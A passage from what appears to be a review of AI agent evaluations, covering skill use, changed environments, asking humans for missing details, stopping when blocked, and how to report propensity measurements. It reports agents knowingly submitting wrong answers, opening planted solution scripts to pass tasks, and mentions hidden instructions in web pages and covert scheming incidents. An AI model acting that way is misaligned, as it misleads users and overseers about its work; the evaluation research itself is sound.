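| GPT-5.5 | 97.2 | 62.5 | 96.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0 | 63.8 | 88.1 | 62.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7 | 57.6 | 70.6 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 | 57.1 |
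| GLM-5.1 | 32.4 | 63.8 | 70.6 | 59.9 |

In Claude Code, the last three models opened the skill in only a third of tasks, but when they did, they followed it about as well as the leaders. This looks like a clear case of agents that can follow a skill but aren't disposed to open it, although they may have opened it mostly on easier tasks. The results in Codex make this difference in difficulty less likely to be the whole explanation. The same three models opened skills about twice as often in Codex, and the share of the procedure they followed fell by only 2 to 5 points. It should have fallen further if they had mainly been skipping skills they couldn't follow.

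The models followed more of the prescribed procedure when they opened the skill. The published averages imply that in Claude Code these models carried out 37% or 38% of the procedure in runs where they never opened the skill, presumably because some of it was ordinary good practice. When they opened it, the figure was 58% to 64%.

Han and colleagues also put the full text of the skill in the agent's initial instructions. This mainly helped models that rarely opened skills. When an agent used the skill both with and without this help, it followed the procedure about equally well in both cases. The researchers infer that the main obstacle is recognising that the skill is relevant, not carrying it out. But their comparison leaves out the runs in which an agent used the skill only because the text was already there, and those runs would show how well it can use the skills it otherwise passes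 over.

They then varied the number of skills installed. Most models reliably opened the relevant skill when it was the only one. They opened it less often when there were ten, and increasing the number to 30 made little further difference. In nearly all the failures, the agent opened no skill at all rather than a wrong one. The models could evidently recognize that the skill was relevant when it was the only one installed. The experiment never required them to choose a skill, so it is unclear whether they failed to notice the relevant one in a longer list or noticed it and didn't bother to open it.

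Opening more skills isn't always an improvement. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were related to a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure, such as writing a release note for software when the skill explains how to build it. Of the six models tested, those that used skills best on the ordinary tasks tended to open them needlessly more often on these. The evidence is thin, though, because the models differed on only nine of the 53 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill needlessly on seven of those nine.

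Opening a skill can also make an agent perform worse. The researchers paired 779 runs in which an agent opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. Agents completed more of the task than their counterparts when they followed the skill closely, and less when they followed it poorly. Willingness to open skills therefore has something like the ideal band that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe for propensities.

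### When the environment changes

Some information is hard to ignore because it gets in the agent's way, as in the changed environments that Singh and colleagues created. To find changes that would matter, they had GPT-5.5 solve a command-line task, list the assumptions behind its solution and design a change to the environment that made one of them false. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same.

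They compare three success rates: $P_{\text{base}}$ in the original environment, $P_{\text{novel}}$ in the changed one, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ in the changed one when the instructions state what has changed. From these they define

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

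The *adaptation gap* $\Delta_{\text{adapt}}$ is how much the agent's performance falls when the environment changes. The *disclosure gain* $\Delta_{\text{disc}}$ is how much it rises again when someone tells the agent about the change, and the *recovery fraction* $\rho_{\text{rec}}$ is the gain divided by the gap. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time in the original environment, 40% in the changed one and 70% when told about the change has a gap of 40 points, a gain of 30 points and a recovery fraction of 75%.

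On 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The largest drop was 49.2 points, for gpt-oss-120b (from 78.6% to 29.4%), and the smallest was about 15 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The recovery fraction averaged 71.7%.

How the researchers chose the tasks explains part of these gaps. They kept a change only if the original solution failed and a revised one worked, so they discarded harmless changes. They also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once in eight attempts after the change, which probably makes its results look better relative to the other models' results.

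Working out what has changed takes ability, so the recovery fraction is not simply the share due to disposition. Singh and colleagues say that the disclosed condition doesn't measure adaptation. The part that disclosure doesn't recover, 28% on average, must come mostly from difficulty in dealing with the change, because the agent knows what is different and still fails.

Their analysis of individual runs gives a better idea of where agents fail. GPT-5.5 judged whether the agent recognised that something was different, diagnosed what it was and revised its strategy.

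| Stage reached, % of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed equally often that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 nearly always went on to find the cause and change its plan. Grok-4.20 recognised the change but never diagnosed it in about 25% of runs, and diagnosed it without revising its strategy in another 8%. Only the runs in that 8% look clearly like cases where the model knew what to do and didn't do it. In the 25%, Grok may have been unable to find the cause or may not have looked for it. The models that adapted poorly also tended to repeat approaches that had already failed.

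A cue that prompted the agent to look for a cause, without naming it, would help to settle this. Singh and colleagues tried something similar on the small model Qwen3-8B, which they had already trained on changed environments. They changed the prompt so that the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Its success rate in changed environments rose from 29.5% to 32.6%, and the adaptation gap shrank by less than 2 points. If disclosing the changes would have recovered 70% of this model's gap, as it did for the larger models, the cue recovered only about a seventh as much. A small model, at least, seems to have more difficulty working out what has changed than remembering to try.

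More reasoning helped some models. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate in changed environments from 22.2% to 35.3%. Its success rate in the original environments also rose, so the gap between the two shrank only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. GPT-5.4-mini's gap fell from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did better in changed environments at medium effort than at high.

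### Training on changed environments

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on different sets of 8,000 tasks. They then tested it on the same 140 pairs, none of which were in the training data. The table gives its success rates in per cent.

| Training | Original environment | Changed environment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
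| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 tasks, each in both versions | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| The same, labelling each action during training | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Ordinary training made the model much better at tasks that went as expected and only slightly better at those that didn't. Replacing half of the tasks with changed versions more than doubled its success in changed environments, with little or no loss of performance elsewhere. A different training method, ECHO, also improved success in changed environments, reaching 26.3% with ordinary tasks alone. On a harder benchmark, training on changed tasks raised success from 2.7% to 5.0% at best, a small gain in absolute terms.

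These results bear on the suggestion by Engländer and colleagues that agents learn to ignore surprises because their training contains so few that matter. Ordinary training didn't make the model worse at handling surprises, but the model learned little about them that way and learned more from training that included relevant surprises. That is encouraging, because none of the training that Engländer and colleagues tried had raised the interaction rate. But an agent can hardly miss a change that makes its command fail, and nobody has shown that a model trained on such changes would also open a useful file that it could easily ignore.

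### Asking a person

Sometimes the missing information isn't in any file, and the agent has to ask for it. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions. One question, for example, is about "quick" pit stops in motor racing but doesn't define "quick". Other tasks contain ambiguous or contradictory requests.

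The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they received every missing detail at the start. In the second, they could use a tool called `ask_human` to question a language model playing a knowledgeable colleague. The model supplied a missing detail if the agent asked about it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. In the third, the agents had no one to ask.

Two measures describe how well an agent asks. Recall is the share of missing details that it obtains, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. The researchers combine them in a score called Ask-F1:

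$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

This score stays low if either measure is low, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that obtained four of five details by asking 50 questions would have a precision of 8% and score only 14.5%. The pass rates in the table are the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts.

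| Model | Pass rate, all details given | Pass rate, with `ask_human` | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
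| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if the models they used for screening passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model came close to 90% with all the details. The near-zero results without the tool and the high results with full information therefore follow from how the tasks were selected. Only the results in the middle condition are findings about the models, because an agent could have scored anywhere between those two extremes.

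Even there, the pass rate makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to obtain every missing detail to pass. The database questions have four missing details each on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of them. If it obtained each one independently, it would get all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on about 36% of the questions, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%. The fall from 91% to 39% is therefore roughly what to expect from an agent that fails to ask about two details in five. Recall is a better measure of how often the agent asks when it should.

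Agents mostly discovered what was missing while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the database question and the `ask_human` tool, with no way to look at the database, its recall dropped from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore has to notice a gap partway through a task and stop to ask about it.

Some direct evidence shows agents noticing a problem and not asking about it. A language model sorted the failed runs by type, and one type covered runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, made something up or knowingly submitted a bad answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 such failures on the database questions while `ask_human` was available, and in eight of them it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. The two GPT models more often acted on mistaken beliefs without any sign of doubt, so they had no reason to ask in those runs.

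Newer models have narrowed the gap somewhat. In a later version of the results, GPT-5.5 passes 29% of all tasks with `ask_human`, Claude Opus 4.7 passes 27% and Claude Opus 4.6 passes 24%. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.5 passes 32%, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall is twice as high.

### An order to ask

Telling a model to ask questions is a good intermediate condition because it doesn't reveal what is missing. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, tried this with complete commercial scaffolds. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 7% of tasks in three attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 3%. The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, with warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". With the best version of this guidance, Codex passed 53% and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, while Claude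 Code passed only 15%.

If full information would have brought Codex to between 80% and 90%, as it generally does on this benchmark, the order closed 55% to 63% of the gap. GPT-5.5 could evidently find most of what was missing once it had to look. The researchers also gave the agents a new tool for asking, because some scaffolds discouraged or prevented questions during a task. Some of the low rate under default settings may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity rather than disposition. GPT-5.5 had done much better than 7% in SWE-agent, the original study's scaffold, without any such warnings.

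For Claude Code, the same calculation gives about 15%, but this is weak evidence about its ability because the strong warnings that worked on Codex added less than one question per attempt. As in the experiments on children's rehearsal, an instruction that fails to produce the behaviour can't show whether the behaviour would have helped. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring the missing requirements from existing code. Perhaps it hadn't been asking because it treated the answers as something it could work out.

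Training can also make agents ask about missing details. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks, separately for databases and programming. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of missing details it had asked about. On 30 new tasks of each kind, recall, precision and pass rate all rose. Training on database questions also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the fact that so few tasks were enough suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

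The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, because every task in the benchmark has at least three details missing. A model that had learned to ask several specific questions about any task would have earned nearly the same rewards, and that habit would also carry over from databases to programming. Including tasks with nothing missing would show whether the model had learned when to ask or only to ask more.

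### Evidence that the agent should stop

An agent may also need to recognise that it can't finish without help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, asked eight models to repair software, then blocked the work, for instance by making the source code read-only. In 98.6% of the runs where only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent's own commands produced enough evidence to show this, after 7.5 steps on average. Even so, about a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

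The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents gathered the evidence as often and as early as before, so the tool changed how they used it. They could already stop and report that their work was unverified, which suggests that many had lacked only encouragement to do so. As a small drawback, agents in ten runs handed over problems that would have gone away if they had kept trying.

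The effect varied greatly between models. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used the new tool. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that detected telltale errors, then sent the agent a reminder to consider what it could still do and a draft request for help listing the errors. With the monitor, the model handed over 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%, and solved unblocked tasks about as often as before.

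## How to read a low interaction rate

Evaluators can misjudge an agent in two opposite ways. They may see it ignore a useful file and conclude that it couldn't have used it, or see it succeed when told to use the file and expect it to do as well when users don't tell it to. With gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the second mistake would mean expecting a pass rate of 82% and getting 56%, and even the 56% came from runs with a planted solution.

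It is tempting to mistake disuse for inability when disuse is good news. If an agent has access to hacking tools and ignores them for a hundred runs, its developer may be glad to report that it can't hack. A company that wants to report success may instead treat what its agent does under orders as evidence of what it does unprompted. For example, it may advertise how well the agent follows instruction files after telling it to open them during testing.

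### Four combinations

An evaluator who measures both unaided interaction and success under forced use can avoid both mistakes.

| Unaided interaction | Success under forced use | What the results support | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The agent can use the information but seldom does in these conditions | Better elicitation when measuring capability; a changed scaffold or training to improve ordinary use |
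| Low | Low | No sign yet that the agent can use the information | A clearer order, in case the agent ignored the first one, then more skill |
| High | High | The agent can use the information and does | None here, though other conditions need checking |
| High | Low | The agent looks at the information but gets little from it | More skill |

Whether a success rate counts as high depends on how often the agent passes without the information and how often the information works when followed exactly. An agent has shown that it can use a file if its pass rate rises from 45% without the file to 82% when it is told to use it, but not if the rate only rises from 80% to 82%.

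A low interaction rate is easiest to misread when it stays low even after the agent is told to investigate, because the agent may be ignoring the instruction rather than lacking the ability to follow it. Claude Code, for example, largely ignored Trinh and colleagues' instruction to ask questions.

When an agent can use information but doesn't, the simplest remedy is often to change the scaffold. For example, the developer can load an instruction file into the prompt instead of waiting for the agent to open it. This works only for information the developer knows about in advance. An agent that has to notice things nobody foresaw needs a general prompt or different training.

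An agent can also investigate a great deal and still do badly. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a series of decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare. In each case, the agent sees a set of values and picks one of four actions, and a hidden rule determines how much each action earns. Between batches of cases, the agent may invent its own cases and see what every action would earn. The rule changes partway through without notice. Scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones.

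Requiring agents to run a minimum number of these trials raised the average number of different trials from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2 points. Leaving earlier cases in view, so that evidence accumulated without any effort by the agent, raised the score by about 9 points. The agents could evidently learn from evidence, but the extra evidence they gathered themselves didn't help. The researchers suspect that the agents choose uninformative trials, but didn't measure this directly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran more trials than Gemini 3.8 Flash (113 against 88) but scored 14 points lower, so ranking the two by number of trials alone would have put them in the wrong order.

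### When the act would be harmful

If the file contains customers' passwords and the agent has no legitimate reason to open it, the developer wants a low interaction rate, but a low rate gives little assurance.

The rate describes a single set of conditions. One instruction raised the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b opened the solution from 37% to 95%. That file was harmless, and a model trained to protect passwords might refuse a similar instruction. But the evaluator has to test this directly, because the rate without the instruction doesn't show what the model would do with it. In use, the instruction might come from a careless user, a malicious one, or an attacker who hides it in a web page that the agent reads.

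Small rates also add up. If an agent does something with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent runs, then

$$\text{expected number} = np, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At gpt-oss-120b's AppWorld rate of 0.53%, 1,000 runs would produce about five interactions on average, with about a 0.5% chance of none. That rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only three calls in 570 runs. Those results are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or about one to fifteen expected interactions in 1,000 runs.

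A model that makes no calls during testing may still make them at a low rate. At medium reasoning effort, the model never called the command in 570 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent runs with no calls.

These calculations assume that the chance of an interaction is the same in every run, but in practice it depends heavily on the task. The table compares the share of tasks on which the agent interacted at least once in ten attempts with the share the formula above gives if the chance is the same on every task. All figures are percentages.

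| Agent and benchmark | Runs with an interaction | Tasks expected to have one in ten attempts | Tasks that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning, Terminal-Bench | 11.1 | 69 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning, SWE-Bench | 17.4 | 85 | 67.4 |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench | 5.9 | 46 | 32.2 |
| GLM-4.5, AppWorld | 2.5 | 22 | 12.3 |

In every row, the agent interacted repeatedly on some tasks and never on many others. At a rate of 0.53%, 1,000 runs should still produce about five interactions if each run is a new task drawn from the same mixture. But repeating a single task 1,000 times may produce none, or hundreds.

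GLM-4.5 made all 14 of its calls to the command in AppWorld on seven of the 57 tasks, and it called the command in a fifth of its attempts at those seven. If the command had been harmful, the overall rate of 2.5% would have understated the risk to a customer whose work resembled those tasks. Evaluators of harmful acts therefore need to report the rates for the worst tasks as well as the average. They also need to run those tasks again, because a high rate over ten attempts may be partly due to chance.

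### Upper limits and natural conditions

Safety evaluators test capability and propensity separately. They test for dangerous capabilities with the strongest elicitation available, because a determined person may do the same, and they test propensity under conditions close to real use.

Strong elicitation matters in capability tests because default settings can hide much of what a model can do. The AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training. The institute's own methods include better prompts, extra tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. It also varies the elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and budgets. An unaided interaction rate involves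 none of this effort, so a low rate is very weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

European rules cover both kinds of test. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere among its signatories. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

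The full text of that chapter, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists capabilities and propensities separately as possible sources of risk. The 14 capabilities include cyberattacks and evading human oversight. The ten propensities include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways and "lack of performance reliability", which probably covers a habit of ignoring useful information.

Signatories have to elicit both capabilities and propensities. The chapter defines elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range a model is likely to reach. For a propensity, this presumably means measuring how strong the tendency becomes as conditions vary, so a single rate under a single prompt wouldn't be enough. Signatories must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must also match the scaffolds and tools of its expected use. For the password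 file, the first requirement calls for a test with a skilful attacker's prompts, and the second for a test with an ordinary customer's prompts.

The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), compared eight companies' practices with this part of the code. It noted, for example, that Anthropic allowed flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reported some results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Counting a success in any of five attempts is useful for estimating the upper limit of what a model can do, but it overstates the model's propensity to do it.

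There is much less official guidance on measuring propensities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The Network defines propensity evaluations as measuring how likely models are to behave in certain ways, but excludes them from the document's scope. It also excludes tests of agents, though it expects much of its advice to apply to them. Solution injection measures the propensities of agents, so both exclusions apply to it. In the United States, NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

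The tests for measuring propensity are also new. For their battery of 28 propensities, Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items, each with an intended range of propensity levels that should lead to the right answer. A second model estimated the range without seeing the intended one. On a seven-level scale, its estimate matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This level of agreement may be good enough to compare models that differ greatly, but not to detect small differences.

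### Do nudges manufacture the behaviour?

A sceptic may object that evaluators create the behaviour they report. If a model deceives after a prompt pushes it to, the result may show only that models follow prompts. The same could apply to useful behaviour, such as when the interaction rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 16 points after a message asked the agent to reflect. The message may have created a tendency to investigate the file that the agent would otherwise never have had.

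*Scheming in the wild* (2026) studies reported incidents in which AI systems acted covertly against people's wishes. It scores an incident zero if the user deliberately engineered the behaviour, unless the system went beyond what the prompt had engineered. By that rule, an agent that runs `solution.sh` because someone ordered it to has shown no disposition to do so. The request to reflect doesn't mention the file, so if an agent then opens it, that decision was at least partly the agent's own.

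The objection applies to a claim about propensity if the evaluator leaves the nudge out of the stated conditions, or if people would never say such a thing to the model in practice. It doesn't apply to claims about capability, because there the nudge is meant to produce the behaviour.

Some nudges are part of ordinary use. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), one scenario tests whether a model sticks to its criticism of a flawed business plan when the user defends the plan by mentioning their experience at a startup accelerator. To check realism, the researchers recruited 100 people to rate 100 scenarios, with five people per scenario, on qualities such as plausibility and naturalness, and concluded from the ratings that the scenarios resemble real interactions. But a plausible situation can still be rare, so a model's failure rate across such scenarios isn't an estimate of its failure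 rate in ordinary use.

Evaluators can also vary the nudge and measure the response, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did with their graded prompts. Their estimates helped predict behaviour on other tasks, which would be unlikely if each result depended on a quirk of one prompt. But if a prompt can move a model almost anywhere on the scale, the model's position under any one prompt depends heavily on that prompt. The experiment therefore supports reporting how a rate changes across prompts, including a neutral one, and not just the highest rate.

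The danger is greatest when evaluators try many prompts and report only the one that worked best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who refine a prompt over several rounds to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can use this record to see how hard the evaluators searched for a prompt that worked when testing a capability, or whether they chose the prompt for its result when testing a propensity.

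### Is it curiosity?

The interaction rate measures what Engländer and colleagues call environmental curiosity, and the word "curiosity" has some support in psychology. In 1960 Daniel Berlyne described curiosity as a drive set off by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. A script that solves the agent's task but has no reason to be there is both surprising and incongruous.

Amayuelas and colleagues rely on the more technical history of the word "curiosity" in machine learning. Early curious systems earned rewards for encountering things they failed to predict. This led to the "noisy TV problem", in which a system keeps watching random static because it can never predict it. Later designs instead rewarded improvement in prediction, which static can't provide. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, formalised much of this work.

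Their four requirements for curiosity (predicting, improving the predictions, acting to learn and retaining the improvement) come from this tradition. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to decide for itself what to investigate. Their example is an agent studying a new material. A random explorer would think up many hypotheses and test them in any order, whereas a curious one would keep several rival hypotheses, work out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and run the experiment it would learn the most from.

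For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, they propose four behavioural tests:

- The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and the evaluator scores the prediction.
- Its predictions improve after it observes the environment, by more than those of a control agent that observes nothing.
- When several actions are about equally useful for the task, it prefers the most informative, and this preference disappears when the evaluator removes its internal reward for learning.
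- Its predictions stay accurate after the evaluator clears its context but leaves its long-term memory.

Solution injection includes none of these tests, and the third shows why its results are hard to interpret as a measure of curiosity. A complete solution is extremely useful for the task, so an agent that cared only about passing would have a strong reason to open it. A test of curiosity would need a file that contains information about the agent's environment but doesn't help it finish the task.

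For the same reason, Amayuelas and colleagues themselves read too much into this evidence. They write that a tool-using agent "does not measurably improve a prediction from its observations" and cite Engländer and colleagues as having reported this. But that study recorded which files agents opened and did not ask them for predictions. An agent could learn from a directory listing what to expect in a file and still not open it.

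They consider the view that a model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations. They accept that this improvement could meet their first two requirements, but argue that it doesn't make the agent choose actions for what it might learn, and that it disappears with the context. Requiring the improvement to last seems too strict a condition for curiosity, since a person with severe amnesia can be intensely curious about the room they are in without remembering it later.

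The measurement differs from both definitions, and that matters more than the dispute over the definition. "Unprompted interaction rate" would be a more accurate name for the SWE-Bench results, but not for the Terminal-Bench results, because the standard prompt there tells the agent to investigate.

### What to report

Someone who reads that an agent rarely used a piece of information needs to know:

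- how many runs there were, how many displayed the information and how many included an interaction, so that they can calculate both the overall and the conditional rate;
- the exact prompt, including any general instruction to explore;
- the scaffold, its tools and the model's reasoning setting;
- the result of at least one oracle condition, and the pass rate without the information;
- error bars that allow for differences between tasks;
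- the model's version and release date, and the date of the test.

Much of this overlaps with the European code. Its glossary, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, suggests that developers show rigour by using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions, varying the strength of prompts and inspecting agents' runs in detail. It also suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. For solution injection, the obvious difference is that real environments seldom contain a finished answer.

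Error bars need the most care because repeated attempts don't add new tasks. Treating all 800 of gpt-oss-120b's Terminal-Bench runs as independent gives its 37.1% interaction rate a standard error of 1.7 points. Modelling its rates on individual tasks with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fitted to the published interaction@1 and interaction@10, doubles the standard error for new tasks of the same kind to about 3.4 points. CAISI tested a more general method, generalised linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

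The dates matter because rates can change quickly from one model to the next, as they did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the programming tasks in *HIL-BENCH*.

A complete entry can be short. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, ran at high reasoning effort in Terminus with only a command shell and a prompt that told it to read the help page. It called the "solution" command in 3 of the 556 runs that displayed it (0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.6% if the runs were independent). It passed 40.5% of runs without the command and 43.1% with it. The oracle field is blank because Engländer and colleagues ran oracle conditions only on Terminal-Bench.
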